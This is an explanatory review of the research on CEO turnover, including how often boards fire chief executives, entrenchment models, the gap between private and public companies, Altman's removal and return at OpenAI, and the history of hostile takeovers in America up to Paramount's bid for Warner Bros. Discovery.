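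Fee and colleagues could not reliably find this effect. Companies that changed their CEO had done much worse than their industries in the preceding year, but those industries had done no worse than other industries. When they sorted companies into five groups by performance relative to the industry, total turnover was almost twice as high in the worst group as in the best. Sorting by industry performance produced only small differences, and for two of their three definitions of turnover, the rate was higher in the best industries than in the worst. They could produce an industry effect by choosing a particular statistical model, but it failed most of their robustness checks.

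They give two reasons why other studies might have found one. First, journalists may be more inclined to call a departure a firing when the company is doing badly. Second, a few companies have extremely high or low returns, which can dominate the results if a study uses raw returns instead of, say, percentile ranks.

The first reason cannot explain Kaplan and Minton's results. They counted all internal departures, without labelling any as forced, and still found that in 1998–2005 a one-standard-deviation fall in industry performance raised turnover by 2.1 points and a similar fall in the overall stock market raised it by 2.9 points. Fee and colleagues' comparison of industries within the same year does not count against the second finding, because a market-wide slump affects all industries at once.

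Kaplan and Minton also question whether it is a mistake to remove a CEO during an industry slump. A declining industry may need someone with different skills, so a board could reasonably replace a CEO who had done nothing wrong. They note that hostile takeovers removed managers in failing industries in the 1980s, and suggest that boards had since taken over that job. On this view, a link between poor industry performance and CEO turnover would be a sign of more effective control, but a departure after bad results would be weaker evidence of how the CEO had performed.

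The industry effect remains unsettled, at least for large companies around 2000, but little of the evidence on performance-induced turnover depends on it. Jenter and Lewellen's main estimates use returns relative to the industry. When they repeated the second method with other measures, including unadjusted returns, the estimated rate of performance-induced turnover stayed between 6.0% and 6.7% a year.

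### The figures for 2024 to 2026

In 2025 the link between performance and CEO turnover seemed almost to disappear at the largest companies. The Conference Board's *CEO Departures Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* (2025) divides the S&P 500 into quarters by total shareholder return (the change in share price plus dividends). Turnover in 2025 was 14% in the bottom quarter and 12% in the other three, compared with 18% and 7% in 2024. The 18% figure comes from OAIMA's *Why CEO Turnover Is Rising in 2025* (2025), a trade association's summary of the same research. It fits the Conference Board's overall rate of 10% for 2024, since a quarter of the companies at 18% and the rest at 7% average 9.75%.

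Jenter and Lewellen's formula can turn these figures into a rough estimate of performance-induced turnover in the bottom quarter, with the other three quarters as the baseline:

| Year | Bottom quarter | Other three quarters | Calculation | Performance-induced turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18% | 7% | (18 − 7) ÷ (100 − 7) | 11.8% |
| 2025 | 14% | 12% | (14 − 12) ÷ (100 − 12) | 2.3% |

There are good reasons to doubt the literal reading of these estimates, that boards of the largest companies all but stopped responding to poor performance within a year. Jenter and Lewellen used the top tenth of companies as their baseline, where hardly any departure should be due to poor results. The baseline here is the top three quarters, which includes many mediocre companies. Some of their CEOs left because of their performance, and the formula wrongly counts those departures as unrelated to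 it, so the estimates are too low in both years. The estimates also don't adjust for the CEO's age.

A wave of retirements may have raised the baseline. More than 11% of S&P 500 CEOs are now between 65 and 69, up from 7% in 2017, according to a Conference Board report cited by ESG Dive. Tonello, Arnold and colleagues (2024) warned in *CEO Succession Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* that older CEOs were postponing retirement and might soon leave in large numbers. CEOs who left in 2025 had served nine years on average, up from seven. But retirements cannot be the whole explanation, because they should also have raised turnover in the bottom quarter, where it fell.

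The numbers are also small. A quarter of the S&P 500 is 125 companies, so the drop from 18% to 14% amounts to five CEOs. If each company's outcome is independent of the others, the gap between the two groups has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points in each year, and the change in that gap between the years has a margin of about 10. The gap narrowed by 9 points, so chance alone could have produced the change.

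The 2025 figures were provisional too, because the Conference Board's data stopped at 3 October and its overall rate of 13% was a projection. Tonello and colleagues had projected 8% for 2024, which the Conference Board later revised to 10%, a change as large as the entire gap in 2025. Other counts show a smaller rise in turnover. Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026) reports that 59 S&P 500 companies appointed a new CEO in 2025, up from 53. Russell Reynolds Associates' *Global CEO Turnover Index Report 2025* reports record departures worldwide but only a marginal increase in the S&P 500.

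The Russell 3000, an index covering most of the American stock market, provides a better check because it includes many more companies. The Conference Board put CEO turnover in the index in 2025 at 18% in the bottom quarter by performance and 11% overall. That implies turnover of just under 9% in the other three quarters, a gap of about 9 points. Tonello and colleagues had found a gap of 11 points in 2024. The formula gives about 10% for 2025, so across the wider market poor performance seems to have raised a CEO's chance of leaving nearly as much as it did the year before.

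exechange also found little change in the Russell 3000. Its method classified 39.8% of CEO departures as forced in 2025, compared with 41.6% in 2024 and a low of 18.7% in 2017. This is weaker evidence, because a poor share price is one of its warning signs.

The Conference Board reported that the gap in CEO turnover between worse and better performers in the S&P 500, measured against their industries, fell from 8.9 percentage points in 2019 to 2.2 in 2020. Albany CEO's *Stock Performance Losing Influence Whether CEO Stays or Goes* (2021) presented this as a sign that boards might be giving more weight to environmental and social concerns. By 2024 the gap was 11 points, on a slightly different measure.

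Russell Reynolds Associates' *Trotz wachsender globaler Unsicherheit*, a German press release, counts 101 announced CEO departures across 13 major stock indices worldwide in the first half of 2026, down from 118 a year earlier and the lowest first-half total since the count began in 2018. Gulf News' *Global CEO exits slump to nine-year low, insiders preferred* suggests that rising share prices may have eased the pressure for change, which would be consistent with Kaplan and Minton's finding that turnover falls when the market does well. But the published totals do not separate good performers from poor ones, so the fall could equally mean that boards have become more patient with CEOs who do badly.

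## What a 2% annual firing rate says about owners' power

Judging by press reports, boards of the largest American companies fire about 2% of their CEOs each year. To tell whether that is too few, as many people think, we need an estimate of how many CEOs a board ought to fire. Taylor (2010) tried to provide one in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?* He built a mathematical model of a board deciding whether to keep its CEO, then asked what the directors would have to believe or want to fire so few.

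### How the model works

In the model, the board does not know how able its CEO is. It hired the CEO from a pool of candidates whose abilities vary, and a replacement's ability would be just as uncertain.

The board learns about the CEO partly from profits. A single year's profit is a poor guide, because it also reflects luck and whatever the previous CEO left behind. Celentano (2020), in *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value?*, extended Taylor's model and wrote the relationship as follows:

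Profitability this year = φ × CEO's ability + (1 − φ) × profitability last year + luck

Profitability here is relative to the industry, and φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a CEO's ability affects profitability. Suppose φ is 0.2, and a CEO who can beat the industry by 5 percentage points in the long run takes over a company that trailed it by 5 points. With average luck, the company will still trail by 3 points in the new CEO's first year (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5).

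Directors also see things that profits do not yet reflect, such as how the CEO spends the working day, changes in market share and projects that have not begun to earn money. Taylor used this information to explain why profits alone predict firings poorly, according to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's online magazine. The board combines everything it learns into a running estimate of the CEO's ability, giving more weight to more reliable evidence.

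When a company replaces its CEO, it pays for severance and a search firm and suffers disruption, which may include the departure of other senior managers. Directors also bear a personal burden that shareholders do not, because they have to spend time on an unpleasant task and may lose an ally or a friend. Taylor calls this burden entrenchment. The term also covers the possibility that directors care less about shareholder value than about working with a CEO they like, because the model cannot separate that preference from the personal burden.

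The board fires the CEO when its estimate of the CEO's ability falls below a threshold. That threshold falls as the two costs rise.

### The perceived cost of firing a CEO

Taylor took CEO departures between 1970 and 2006 from *Forbes* magazine's annual list of CEO pay and used *Wall Street Journal* stories to decide which were firings. Nobody can observe what a firing costs the directors personally, so he estimated it from the firing rate. Boards in his model fired fewer CEOs as the assumed cost rose, and they fired as few as real boards only if the average board behaved as if replacing the CEO would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributes most of this cost to entrenchment rather than a real cost to shareholders.

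Knowledge at Wharton gives a much larger total of $1.3 billion, made up of $300 million in real costs and $1 billion in entrenchment. The two totals may describe companies of different sizes. *How Important are Dismissals in CEO Incentives?* (Remesal, 2018) puts Taylor's estimate at 6% of a company's assets, which would be $200 million for a company with $3.3 billion in assets and $1.3 billion for one with about $22 billion.

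With the larger figures, a board that cared only about shareholders would replace its CEO whenever it expected a gain of more than $300 million before costs. A typical board would wait until the expected gain exceeded $1.3 billion. If replacing the CEO would gain $800 million, a typical board would therefore keep the CEO, at a net cost to shareholders of $500 million.

The model predicts that if entrenchment disappeared and nothing else changed, S&P 500 boards would fire 13% of their CEOs a year instead of 2%. Shareholder value would rise by a one-time 3%. Profitability would improve by only 0.5%, partly because bad CEOs would still do damage before the board recognised them, and partly because companies would pay to change CEOs more often. Boards already fire the worst CEOs, so most of the additional firings would be of CEOs who were bad but not terrible.

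Taylor leaves open whether shareholders would have been better off without any entrenchment. They might accept a CEO-friendly board to attract a talented CEO, for example. He expects fewer people would want the job if boards fired CEOs more freely, since research shows that a fired CEO who finds another company to run typically moves to one that is 90% smaller.

In the larger half of the S&P 500, the estimated entrenchment cost was slightly below zero, perhaps because directors there have public reputations to protect. Under the model, a low firing rate at these companies is therefore about what shareholders should want. Entrenchment was also lower in 1990–2006 than in the two decades before.

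The biggest weakness is that Taylor calculates entrenchment by subtracting the real cost from the total, so anything the model omits that keeps recorded firings low will look like entrenchment. If the press misses two firings for every one it reports, boards are firing 6% of CEOs a year, and a much smaller cost would explain their behaviour. Jenter and Lewellen's estimates of performance-induced turnover, 4.4% to 6.4% a year, support this objection, although they include CEOs who quit before the board acted.

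### Two groups with the same firing rate

A low firing rate is ambiguous even if researchers identify every firing correctly. Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 companies, Dogwood and Elm, could both fire 2% of their CEOs each year. Dogwood's boards fire all 20 CEOs who turn out to be bad, while Elm has 100 bad CEOs a year and its boards fire one in five of them.

| Invented group | CEOs who turn bad each year | Share of them whom boards fire | Firing rate |
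|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Elm | 10% | 20% | 2% |

The firing rate is the product of the two middle columns, but only the share of bad CEOs whom boards fire indicates how effective owners' control is. In Elm, 80 bad CEOs keep their jobs each year. If they stay another three years on average, about 240 of the 1,000 companies have a bad CEO at any given time.

Outsiders see only results, which depend partly on luck, so several explanations can fit the same low firing rate. An outsider who knew which CEOs were bad could tell the two groups apart.

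| Explanation | What happens | Could owners remove a bad CEO? |
|---|---|---|
| Good selection | Boards seldom appoint a bad CEO | Unknown, because the need rarely arises |
| Deterrence | CEOs do better because they expect to lose the job otherwise | Yes |
| Slow learning | Boards cannot yet tell a bad CEO from an unlucky one | Yes, once they know |
| Costly replacement | Changing CEOs would cost the company more than it gained | Yes, but they would choose not to |
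| Hidden removals | Boards push CEOs out and announce a retirement | Yes |
| Entrenchment | Boards keep CEOs whom shareholders would replace | Often not |

These explanations can all be true at once, so the useful question is how much each contributes.

### Choosing and judging CEOs

Good selection is unlikely to be the main reason for the low firing rate, because CEOs seem to differ widely in quality. Lyman's 2025 draft, *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimated a model on 42,513 company-years at North American listed companies between 1994 and 2019. At the median-sized company, a CEO at the 95th percentile of quality generates $155 million a year more in cash flow than one at the 5th. Among CEOs at the 90th percentile of pay, roughly one in four is worse than the average replacement. *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching* (Nickerson,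 2013) also found evidence of a considerable cost from poor matches between companies and their CEOs.

Boards often prepare badly for choosing a new CEO. Celentano and Mello (2024), in *Why Do Firms Often Not Have a CEO Succession Plan?*, cite research showing that more than 40% of American public companies disclose no succession plan, and a survey in which boards could not name a successor in a third of cases when the CEO stepped down.

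There is better evidence that boards learn slowly. Lyman estimates that after 15 years, a board still has roughly 40% of its initial uncertainty about its CEO. If uncertainty means variance and each year is equally informative, the first year removes only about 9% of it. A board whose new CEO finished 10 points below expectations would then lower its estimate of the CEO's ability by less than one point, so even directors with no loyalty to the CEO would often be right to wait.

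However, Taylor's and Lyman's models both include slow learning, and without substantial entrenchment neither can explain why boards fire so few CEOs. Their estimates are not fully independent, because Lyman builds on Taylor's framework and also uses press-based labels to identify firings.

### Hidden removals and the cost of replacement

Remesal treated every departure as a possible dismissal instead of labelling departures in advance, and used a model to estimate which ones poor performance had caused. His data covered American CEOs appointed between 1993 and 2013. He estimated that boards dismiss only 1.2% of CEOs a year for poor performance, and that replacing one costs 3.4% of the company's assets, or $64 million at the median company.

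This is surprising because Jenter and Lewellen also did not use labels, yet they attributed several times as many departures to performance. One likely reason is that Remesal's model measures CEO performance by company cash flow, whereas Jenter and Lewellen used stock returns, which predict dismissals much better than accounting profits do. Remesal's low estimate is therefore weak evidence against hidden removals, especially when board minutes show that some occur.

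Remesal's results suggest that factors other than entrenchment also make replacing a CEO expensive. Independent directors, who have no significant ties to the company or its managers, should find it easier to fire a CEO. But at small companies, more independent boards faced higher replacement costs. Remesal suggests that these companies may struggle to find a suitable successor. At big companies, the cost was 4% higher where fewer directors were independent. This small difference fits entrenchment better.

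Lyman likewise found that the cost of replacing a CEO was only about 15% higher for boards with low independence than for those with high independence. Celentano's 2020 model predicts that requiring a minimum number of independent directors would have only a modest effect. Formal ties to the company therefore seem to explain little of any reluctance directors have to fire CEOs.

Boards are also partly responsible for how much it costs to replace a CEO. Celentano and Mello estimate that a succession plan reduces the company's cost of changing CEOs by up to a third and makes the board's assessment of a successor 25% more accurate. They found no significant fall in profits when companies adopted such plans, yet boards behaved as if adopting one cost 4% of the company's assets, probably because planning takes directors' time and may offend the current CEO. In their model, requiring every company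 to have a plan would raise shareholder value by 3.1%.

A board without a successor may therefore be right that firing the CEO would be expensive, but only because it avoided an awkward conversation about succession years earlier. In Taylor's model, the resulting disruption would be a real cost, although better control by owners might have prevented much of it. The evidence on succession plans calls for caution because Celentano and Mello identified plans by searching companies' filings for phrases such as "succession planning". Companies that mention a plan may be better run in other ways, and some plans may be formalities.

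### Threats that boards rarely carry out

A CEO who expects to lose the job after poor results may work harder or drop a bad acquisition, so the board never has to act. If this deterrence worked perfectly, the firing rate would be close to zero even though owners were firmly in control. Activist investors may deter managers in the same way, without replacing them.

CEO pay provides indirect evidence of owners' power, because a company can motivate its CEO with bonuses and shares, the threat of dismissal, or both. If the threat is weak, the company has to pay more. In Remesal's model, big companies with weak governance could cut incentive pay by 30% if replacing a CEO cost them no more than it costs their better-governed counterparts. The dismissal rate would change relatively little, so most of the saving would come from a more credible threat rather than more firings.

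Lyman estimates that average CEO pay would be 9.1% lower without entrenchment. The top fifth of CEOs by quality gain about $907,000 a year from it, compared with $45,000 for the bottom fifth. Both calculations assume that CEOs respond to the threat of dismissal as economic theory predicts. They show that the threat can deter CEOs effectively even when few are fired, but they do not measure how many CEOs change their behaviour.

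### Private companies, where owners are stronger

If scattered shareholders are the reason boards fire so few CEOs, companies with a few large owners should replace their CEOs more often. *CEO Turnover–Performance Sensitivity in Private Firms* (Gao, Harford and Li, 2017) compared American companies listed on the main stock exchanges with large private companies from 2001 to 2011. The five largest outside shareholders owned 49% of the average private company and 18% of the average public one.

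| | Public companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| Company-years | 39,601 | 6,164 |
| All CEO turnover per year | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Departures classed as forced | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Departures classed as voluntary | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The private companies replaced fewer CEOs, and their decisions depended less on performance. When return on assets fell by 9 percentage points, the chance of CEO turnover rose by 1.5 points at public companies and 0.9 points at private ones. These differences remained after Gao and colleagues controlled for the CEO's ownership, whether the CEO was a founder, board independence and ownership concentration.

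Public and private companies force out CEOs at almost identical rates, so the difference in total turnover comes from exits that Parrino's method classes as voluntary. Gao and colleagues suggest that public companies may describe firings more gently. But forced departures alone were still more strongly linked to performance at public companies than at private ones.

Gao and colleagues think impatient investors may be part of the reason. Among public companies, those with more short-term shareholders changed CEOs more often and reacted more strongly to poor results. Performance also improved less after public companies changed CEOs. In the following year, their return on assets was 2.3 percentage points higher than at similar companies that had kept their CEO, compared with 3.5 points for private companies. This could mean that the boards of public companies fire some CEOs too soon.

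Strong owners may also have less need to fire the CEO. A large shareholder with good access to the company can redirect the CEO instead, and can see whether a bad year was the CEO's fault. Gao and colleagues cite a study by Cornelli and Karakaş of British companies that private equity funds took private. These funds have the power to replace a CEO, yet after they took over, CEO turnover fell and became less sensitive to performance.

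The comparison is limited because the private companies in the sample were not typical family businesses. They had to file public accounts, usually because they had many shareholders or had issued public debt. An earlier study of the *Forbes* list by Coles, Lemmon and Naveen found no difference in sensitivity between public and private companies. Still, low turnover is hard to read as a sign of weak owners when companies with more concentrated ownership have even lower turnover.

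### When shareholders misjudge the CEO

Pressure from shareholders can also lead boards to fire the wrong CEOs. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, distinguish between protecting the CEO from the board and protecting the board from shareholders. In their model, directors face one penalty for going against the CEO and another for going against the shareholders. The board can tell the CEO's ability from luck, but shareholders may blame or credit the CEO for both.

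Suppose an average replacement has a quality of 0, going against the CEO costs the directors 3, and going against shareholders costs them 2. If the directors could ignore shareholders, they would fire any CEO below −3. Once they have to take shareholders into account, the outcome for some CEOs depends on luck:

| CEO's quality | If the board can ignore shareholders | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Below −5 | Fired | Fired |
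| −5 to −3 | Fired | Kept if lucky |
| −3 to −1 | Kept | Fired if unlucky |
| Above −1 | Kept | Kept |

In this example, shareholder pressure protects some of the worse CEOs and removes some of the better ones. If shareholders judged ability correctly, enough pressure would lead the board to fire every below-average CEO.

If protection mainly keeps bad CEOs in office, well-protected companies should perform worse, both before a firing and under the CEOs they keep. If it mainly lets boards avoid firing CEOs for bad luck, those companies should perform better in both cases. Fisman and colleagues tested these predictions on S&P 1500 companies between 1994 and 2007, measuring protection by how many of 24 antitakeover provisions each company had. The better-protected companies performed better in both cases. The benefit was greatest where the CEO was new or the board was mostly independent, the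 conditions under which a CEO would be most exposed to shareholders' moods.

Their firing rate was over 4% a year, about twice Taylor's, largely because they used a broader definition. They counted every departure before age 60 as a firing unless the CEO died or later ran another company in the same database, so their count must include some CEOs who left by choice.

The evidence is only suggestive, because companies choose many of their own defences and those that adopt more may differ in other ways. Studies of changes in the law are a better test of cause and effect. Fisman and colleagues also had to decide whether the 24 provisions protect boards or CEOs. One of their three reasons for choosing boards is that this interpretation fits their results, which is circular. They accept that, on average, research finds entrenchment harmful to companies.

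Their model also weakens Gao and colleagues' argument about impatient investors. Performance should improve more after a firing if the board ignores bad luck, but also if the board is so loyal that it fires only terrible CEOs. The larger improvement at private companies could therefore mean that their boards judge CEOs better or wait too long to fire them. Gao and colleagues compared companies with similar past performance, which helps, but two CEOs with the same results may still differ in ability.

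Taylor could be right, and so could Fisman and colleagues. A board may be both too close to its CEO and too anxious about its shareholders, so that it keeps some CEOs it should fire and wrongly fires others. Giving shareholders more power would correct the first mistake but make the second more common.

### Sam Altman's removal and return at OpenAI

A recorded firing can also be misleading if the removal does not last. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed Sam Altman as CEO and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

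Over the following weekend the directors failed to agree terms for Altman's return, then appointed an interim CEO from outside. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had removed him, also signed. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors left the board.

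Shareholders did not vote on any of this. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, its directors owed their duty to its mission rather than to investors, and Microsoft had no seat on the board. The case is therefore evidence of a board's control over a CEO rather than of owners' power.

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and a law firm later concluded that they had acted within their discretion. But they lacked effective control, because the staff and the main investor could leave with him and take most of what made the organisation valuable. In the terms of Taylor's model, the cost of replacing Altman came close to the value of the whole business. This would have been a real loss to the organisation rather than a private cost to the directors, but the prospect of it protected Altman as well as entrenchment could have.

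*A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* describes a related problem, in which a CEO can punish directors who vote for a dismissal that fails. At OpenAI the vote succeeded, but three of the directors lost their seats after the dismissal was reversed. A director who expects that outcome has good reason to keep even a bad CEO.

A dataset built from announcements would record the case as a forced departure, while one that compared the CEO's name at the end of 2022 and 2023 would record no change. Researchers need to check that a removed CEO did not return before treating the removal as evidence of control.

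## Hostile takeovers of American companies since 1965

When a company has a bad CEO and its board won't act, shareholders can still sell their shares to a buyer who will. In *Mergers and the market for corporate control*, Manne (1965, reprinted 2009) argued that this gives small shareholders "both power and protection". If so, the separation of ownership from control is much less worrying than Berle and Means thought.

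Manne's argument depends on a company's share price rising and falling with the quality of its management. He later set out the steps in Reason's *In Defense of the Corporate Coup*. If managers run a company worse than someone else would, the shares trade at a discount. A rival team notices, offers the shareholders more than the market price, takes control and profits as the company recovers.

Suppose a company has 10 million shares that would be worth $100 each under good managers but trade at $60 under the present ones. A buyer who pays $80 a share spends $800 million on a company that could be worth $1 billion under better management. The old shareholders gain $20 a share, the buyer gains $200 million before the costs of the bid and the turnaround, and the managers lose their jobs. If those costs would exceed $200 million, nobody bids $80, so even in Manne's account managers can run a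 company somewhat badly without much risk.

Manne expected takeovers to remove some managers and the fear of a takeover to make others do better. Researchers can count takeovers, but the threat of one is harder to observe. The threat can also distort the share price, on which his argument depends, because investors who hope for a bid may buy shares in a badly run company and push up the price. Finance professors quoted by Knowledge at Wharton think this may be why various studies found little evidence that low share prices attract bidders.

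### What counts as a hostile takeover

*Do Takeover Laws Matter?* (Cain, McKeon and Solomon, 2014) traces hostile takeovers of listed American companies from 1965 to 2013, excluding financial firms, utilities, railroads and airlines. Its data cover 198,845 company-years, in which 4,453 companies left the stock market through a merger or takeover.

They defined a hostile takeover as an "unsolicited deal accompanied by target resistance for a period of time". For the years since 1975 they used existing datasets. For 1965–1974 they started with companies that had disappeared from stock-market records after a merger, then read *Wall Street Journal* articles to see whether the target had resisted. They dropped any case for which they found no article.

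The series includes only completed takeovers. For the early years, the search could not find failed bids, because it covered only companies that had left the stock market, and a company that fought off its bidder stayed on it. Completed takeovers are also the ones in which control certainly changed hands.

A takeover bid can change a company even if it fails. *The Disciplinary Role of Failed Takeover Attempts* (Liu, 2016) found that CEO turnover after a failed bid was 21% greater than at similar companies with no bid. The targets were also 14% more likely to restructure while the bid was under way, and those that restructured were less likely to change their CEO afterwards. A count of completed takeovers therefore misses some CEOs who lost their jobs because of a bid and others who kept them by restructuring.

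### Two ways to measure the decline

Cain and colleagues report the yearly hazard rate for hostile takeovers and the hostile share, which is the percentage of completed takeovers that were hostile.

| Period | Hazard rate | Hostile share of takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | – | 40% in 1967, 8.3% by 1969 |
| 1970s | 0.52% in 1973, the highest in the series | Peak of 28.9% |
| 1980s | 0.23% in 1987 | Another, later peak |
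| Since then | Near zero to 0.10% since 1995 | Below 5% on average since the late 1980s |

Both measures fell steeply, but they answer different questions. The hazard rate shows how much danger a company's managers were in, while the hostile share shows how often buyers who succeeded had to overcome resistance. The two are connected by a simple formula:

Hazard rate = share of companies acquired in the year × hostile share of those acquisitions

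If buyers acquire 100 of 10,000 companies and 40 of the deals are hostile, the hostile share is 40% and the hazard rate is 0.4%. If friendly deals then increase from 60 to 360 while hostile deals stay at 40, the hostile share drops to 10%. The hazard rate is still 0.4%, so managers are in as much danger of a hostile takeover as before.

The same formula explains why the two measures peaked in different years. The hazard rate peaked at 0.52% in 1973, when the hostile share was at most 28.9%, so buyers must have acquired at least 1.8% of companies that year (0.52% ÷ 28.9%). In 1967, 40% of takeovers were hostile but the hazard rate was no higher than 0.52%, so buyers can have acquired no more than 1.3% of companies (0.52% ÷ 40%). Takeovers were less likely to be hostile in 1973 than in 1967, but a larger share of companies was acquired.

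The hazard rate is the better measure for judging owners' power, because a boom in friendly mergers doesn't affect it. The rate is very small. Kaplan and Minton's turnover figures imply an average CEO tenure of 6.7 years. Over that period, a company would face a 3.4% chance of a hostile takeover at the 1973 rate and a 0.7% chance at a rate of 0.10% a year. The series covers about 4,060 companies in an average year, so a rate of 0.10% means about four takeovers a year.

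### Whether takeovers hit badly run companies

If Manne was right, buyers should choose badly run companies and then replace their managers. Martin and McConnell tested this in *Corporate Performance, Corporate Takeovers, and Management Turnover* (1991), using 253 successful takeovers between 1958 and 1984. All began with a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from shareholders.

In the five years before the takeover, an average of 9.9% of the targets changed their top manager each year. From the announcement to a year after completion, about 14 months on average, 41.9% of them did. Some of those managers would have left anyway. Jenter and Lewellen's formula, which adjusts for this, suggests that the takeovers removed about 34% of the top managers who would otherwise have stayed.

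To see whether these were the managers who had done badly, Martin and McConnell compared each target's stock returns with its industry's from four years to three months before the bid. They stopped at three months so that rumours of an offer would not distort the results.

| Targets | Number | Earlier return relative to industry |
|---|---|---|
| All | 253 | −6.6% |
| Top manager left within about two years | 141 | −15.4% |
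| Top manager stayed | 112 | +4.4% |
| Hostile takeovers | 127 | −8.5% |
| Friendly takeovers | 126 | −4.8% |

Only the −15.4% is too far from zero to be easily explained by chance. The targets as a whole had therefore not clearly done worse than their competitors, but those whose managers left had lagged well behind. Buyers seem to have acquired both good and bad performers and mainly replaced the managers of the bad ones.

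Top managers left at nearly the same rate after hostile and friendly takeovers, with 42.5% and 41.3% respectively leaving in the first period. Counting only hostile takeovers would therefore have missed about half of the cases in which top managers lost their jobs because of a takeover.

Several other studies, reviewed in *Do Takeover Targets Underperform?* (2003), disagree about whether targets performed badly before the bid. In one, the shares of 211 companies acquired between 1962 and 1976 had done 14.8% worse than predicted from market movements, over a period of more than a year that ended shortly before the bid. In another, the shares of 85 targets from 1969 to 1974 had done 4.9% better than predicted over almost five years.

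*Characteristics of Targets of Hostile and Friendly Takeovers* (Morck, Shleifer and Vishny, 1988) followed 454 members of the 1980 Fortune 500, of which 82 were sold or went through a management buyout between 1981 and 1985. It classed 40 of these deals as hostile. The hostile targets were typically older and slower-growing than the friendly ones. A member of the founding family helped to run 10% of the hostile targets, compared with 40% of the friendly ones and 24% of the whole sample.

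*Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* (1988), by the same three economists, compared takeovers with cases in which a company replaced its whole top team without being sold. It used Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its physical assets. A low q means investors think the assets are worth little in their current use.

| What happened in 1981–1985 | Average Tobin's q in 1980 |
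|---|---|
| Hostile takeover | 0.52 |
| Complete change of top managers, without a takeover | 0.73 |
| Friendly takeover | 0.77 |
| None of these | 0.93 |

Companies that replaced their top team had done badly compared with their industry, which was usually healthy, while hostile targets tended to be in troubled industries. Morck and colleagues concluded that boards could recognise a CEO who fell behind competitors, but when the whole industry was declining, they were unsure whom to blame or were unwilling to close plants and cut wages. Hostile bidders were more willing to do so, and they more often targeted companies dominated by one relatively young executive, whom the board was less likely to remove.

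This seems to contradict Martin and McConnell, who found that targets came from industries that had beaten the market. The difference may be partly because Martin and McConnell measured the change in share prices over several years, while q depends on share prices at one date. An industry can still have a low valuation after a few good years. Morck and colleagues also studied only very large companies over a much shorter period.

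A low q doesn't prove that the managers were bad, either. Foreign competition or new technology may have made the company's factories obsolete, and the bidder may have wanted to close or sell them, as the best available manager might also have done. Still, if the old managers refused, the takeover redirected the company against their wishes.

*Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research on mergers and concludes that the hostile takeover market "produces no meaningful benefits at all" in disciplining poor managers. This is hard to reconcile with Martin and McConnell's evidence that buyers replaced underperforming managers. But takeovers could be effective at removing such managers without doing much to improve companies, since replacing a manager does not guarantee better performance.

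### Three explanations for the decline

Owners may have lost a means of disciplining managers when hostile takeovers became rare. *The decline of takeovers and disciplinary managerial turnover* (Mikkelson and Partch, 1997) compared 1984–1988, when takeovers were common, with 1989–1993, when they were not. Among the quarter of companies with the lowest operating income relative to their assets, 33% replaced their president, CEO and board chair in the first period and 17% did in the second.

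None of the companies in this study had been acquired, so a new owner cannot have removed any of these managers. The difference in turnover is therefore better evidence about the threat of takeover than a count of completed deals. Boards apparently replaced more managers when a bidder might otherwise have done so.

*Managerial discipline and corporate restructuring following performance declines* reports similar results for 1985–1992. Takeover threats fell sharply after 1988, and disciplinary turnover fell with them. Shareholder activists such as public pension funds began to target more companies, but made up for only part of the decline.

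Both studies compare one short period with the next, so anything else that changed around 1989 could have contributed to the difference. The United States went into recession in 1990, and many states had just passed laws to protect companies from takeovers. The results are still what we would expect if the threat of takeover had kept boards alert.

A second explanation is that others took over disciplining managers, as Kaplan and Minton suggested boards had done. They found a stronger link between poor returns and CEO turnover in 1998–2005, which is compatible with Mikkelson and Partch's results because those end in 1993. Discipline may have weakened for several years after hostile takeovers declined, then recovered as boards became stricter and, later, as activist hedge funds pressured managers.

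The third explanation is that takeovers continued but managers stopped fighting them openly. A CEO who expects to lose may instead negotiate a higher price or a generous severance deal. Morck and colleagues acknowledged that managers in some of the deals they classed as friendly may have agreed only because defeat was imminent. Cain and colleagues suggest that some bidders who would once have made a hostile offer may now have to complete the deal on friendly terms. They found that takeovers overall became more common during the period they studied, so the decline in hostile deals was not part of a general decline.

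Many CEOs still lose their jobs through takeovers. According to Kaplan and Minton, takeovers and bankruptcies added 3.7 percentage points a year to CEO turnover at large companies from 1998 to 2005, while the hazard rate for hostile takeovers was no more than 0.10%. But they found no significant link between these extra departures and poor returns, as there should have been if friendly deals had replaced hostile ones as a way to remove bad managers.

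The evidence therefore supports the second explanation better for the years around 2000 and the first better for the early 1990s. Some bids surely turned friendly under threat, but nobody can tell how many from the final agreements, because a CEO who gave in signed the same kind of document as one who wanted to sell.

### Paramount's bid for Warner Bros. Discovery

The series published in *Do takeover laws matter?* (2017) ends in 2014, so it does not show whether the hazard rate for hostile takeovers has changed since. The series covers about 4,000 companies, so a single takeover raises that year's rate by 0.025 percentage points, a quarter of the highest annual rate since 1995. Classifying one disputed case differently can therefore change a year's rate noticeably.

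Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery is an example of a hostile takeover. In December 2025 Warner, which owned HBO and CNN, agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix. Days later Paramount (2025) offered Warner's shareholders $30 a share in cash for the whole company, 139% above Warner's share price in September, before the contest had affected it. Paramount said it was going directly to the shareholders because the board was pursuing an inferior deal. The trade press, including TV Technology's *Paramount Launches Hostile Bid for Warner Bros. Discovery*, called the bid hostile.

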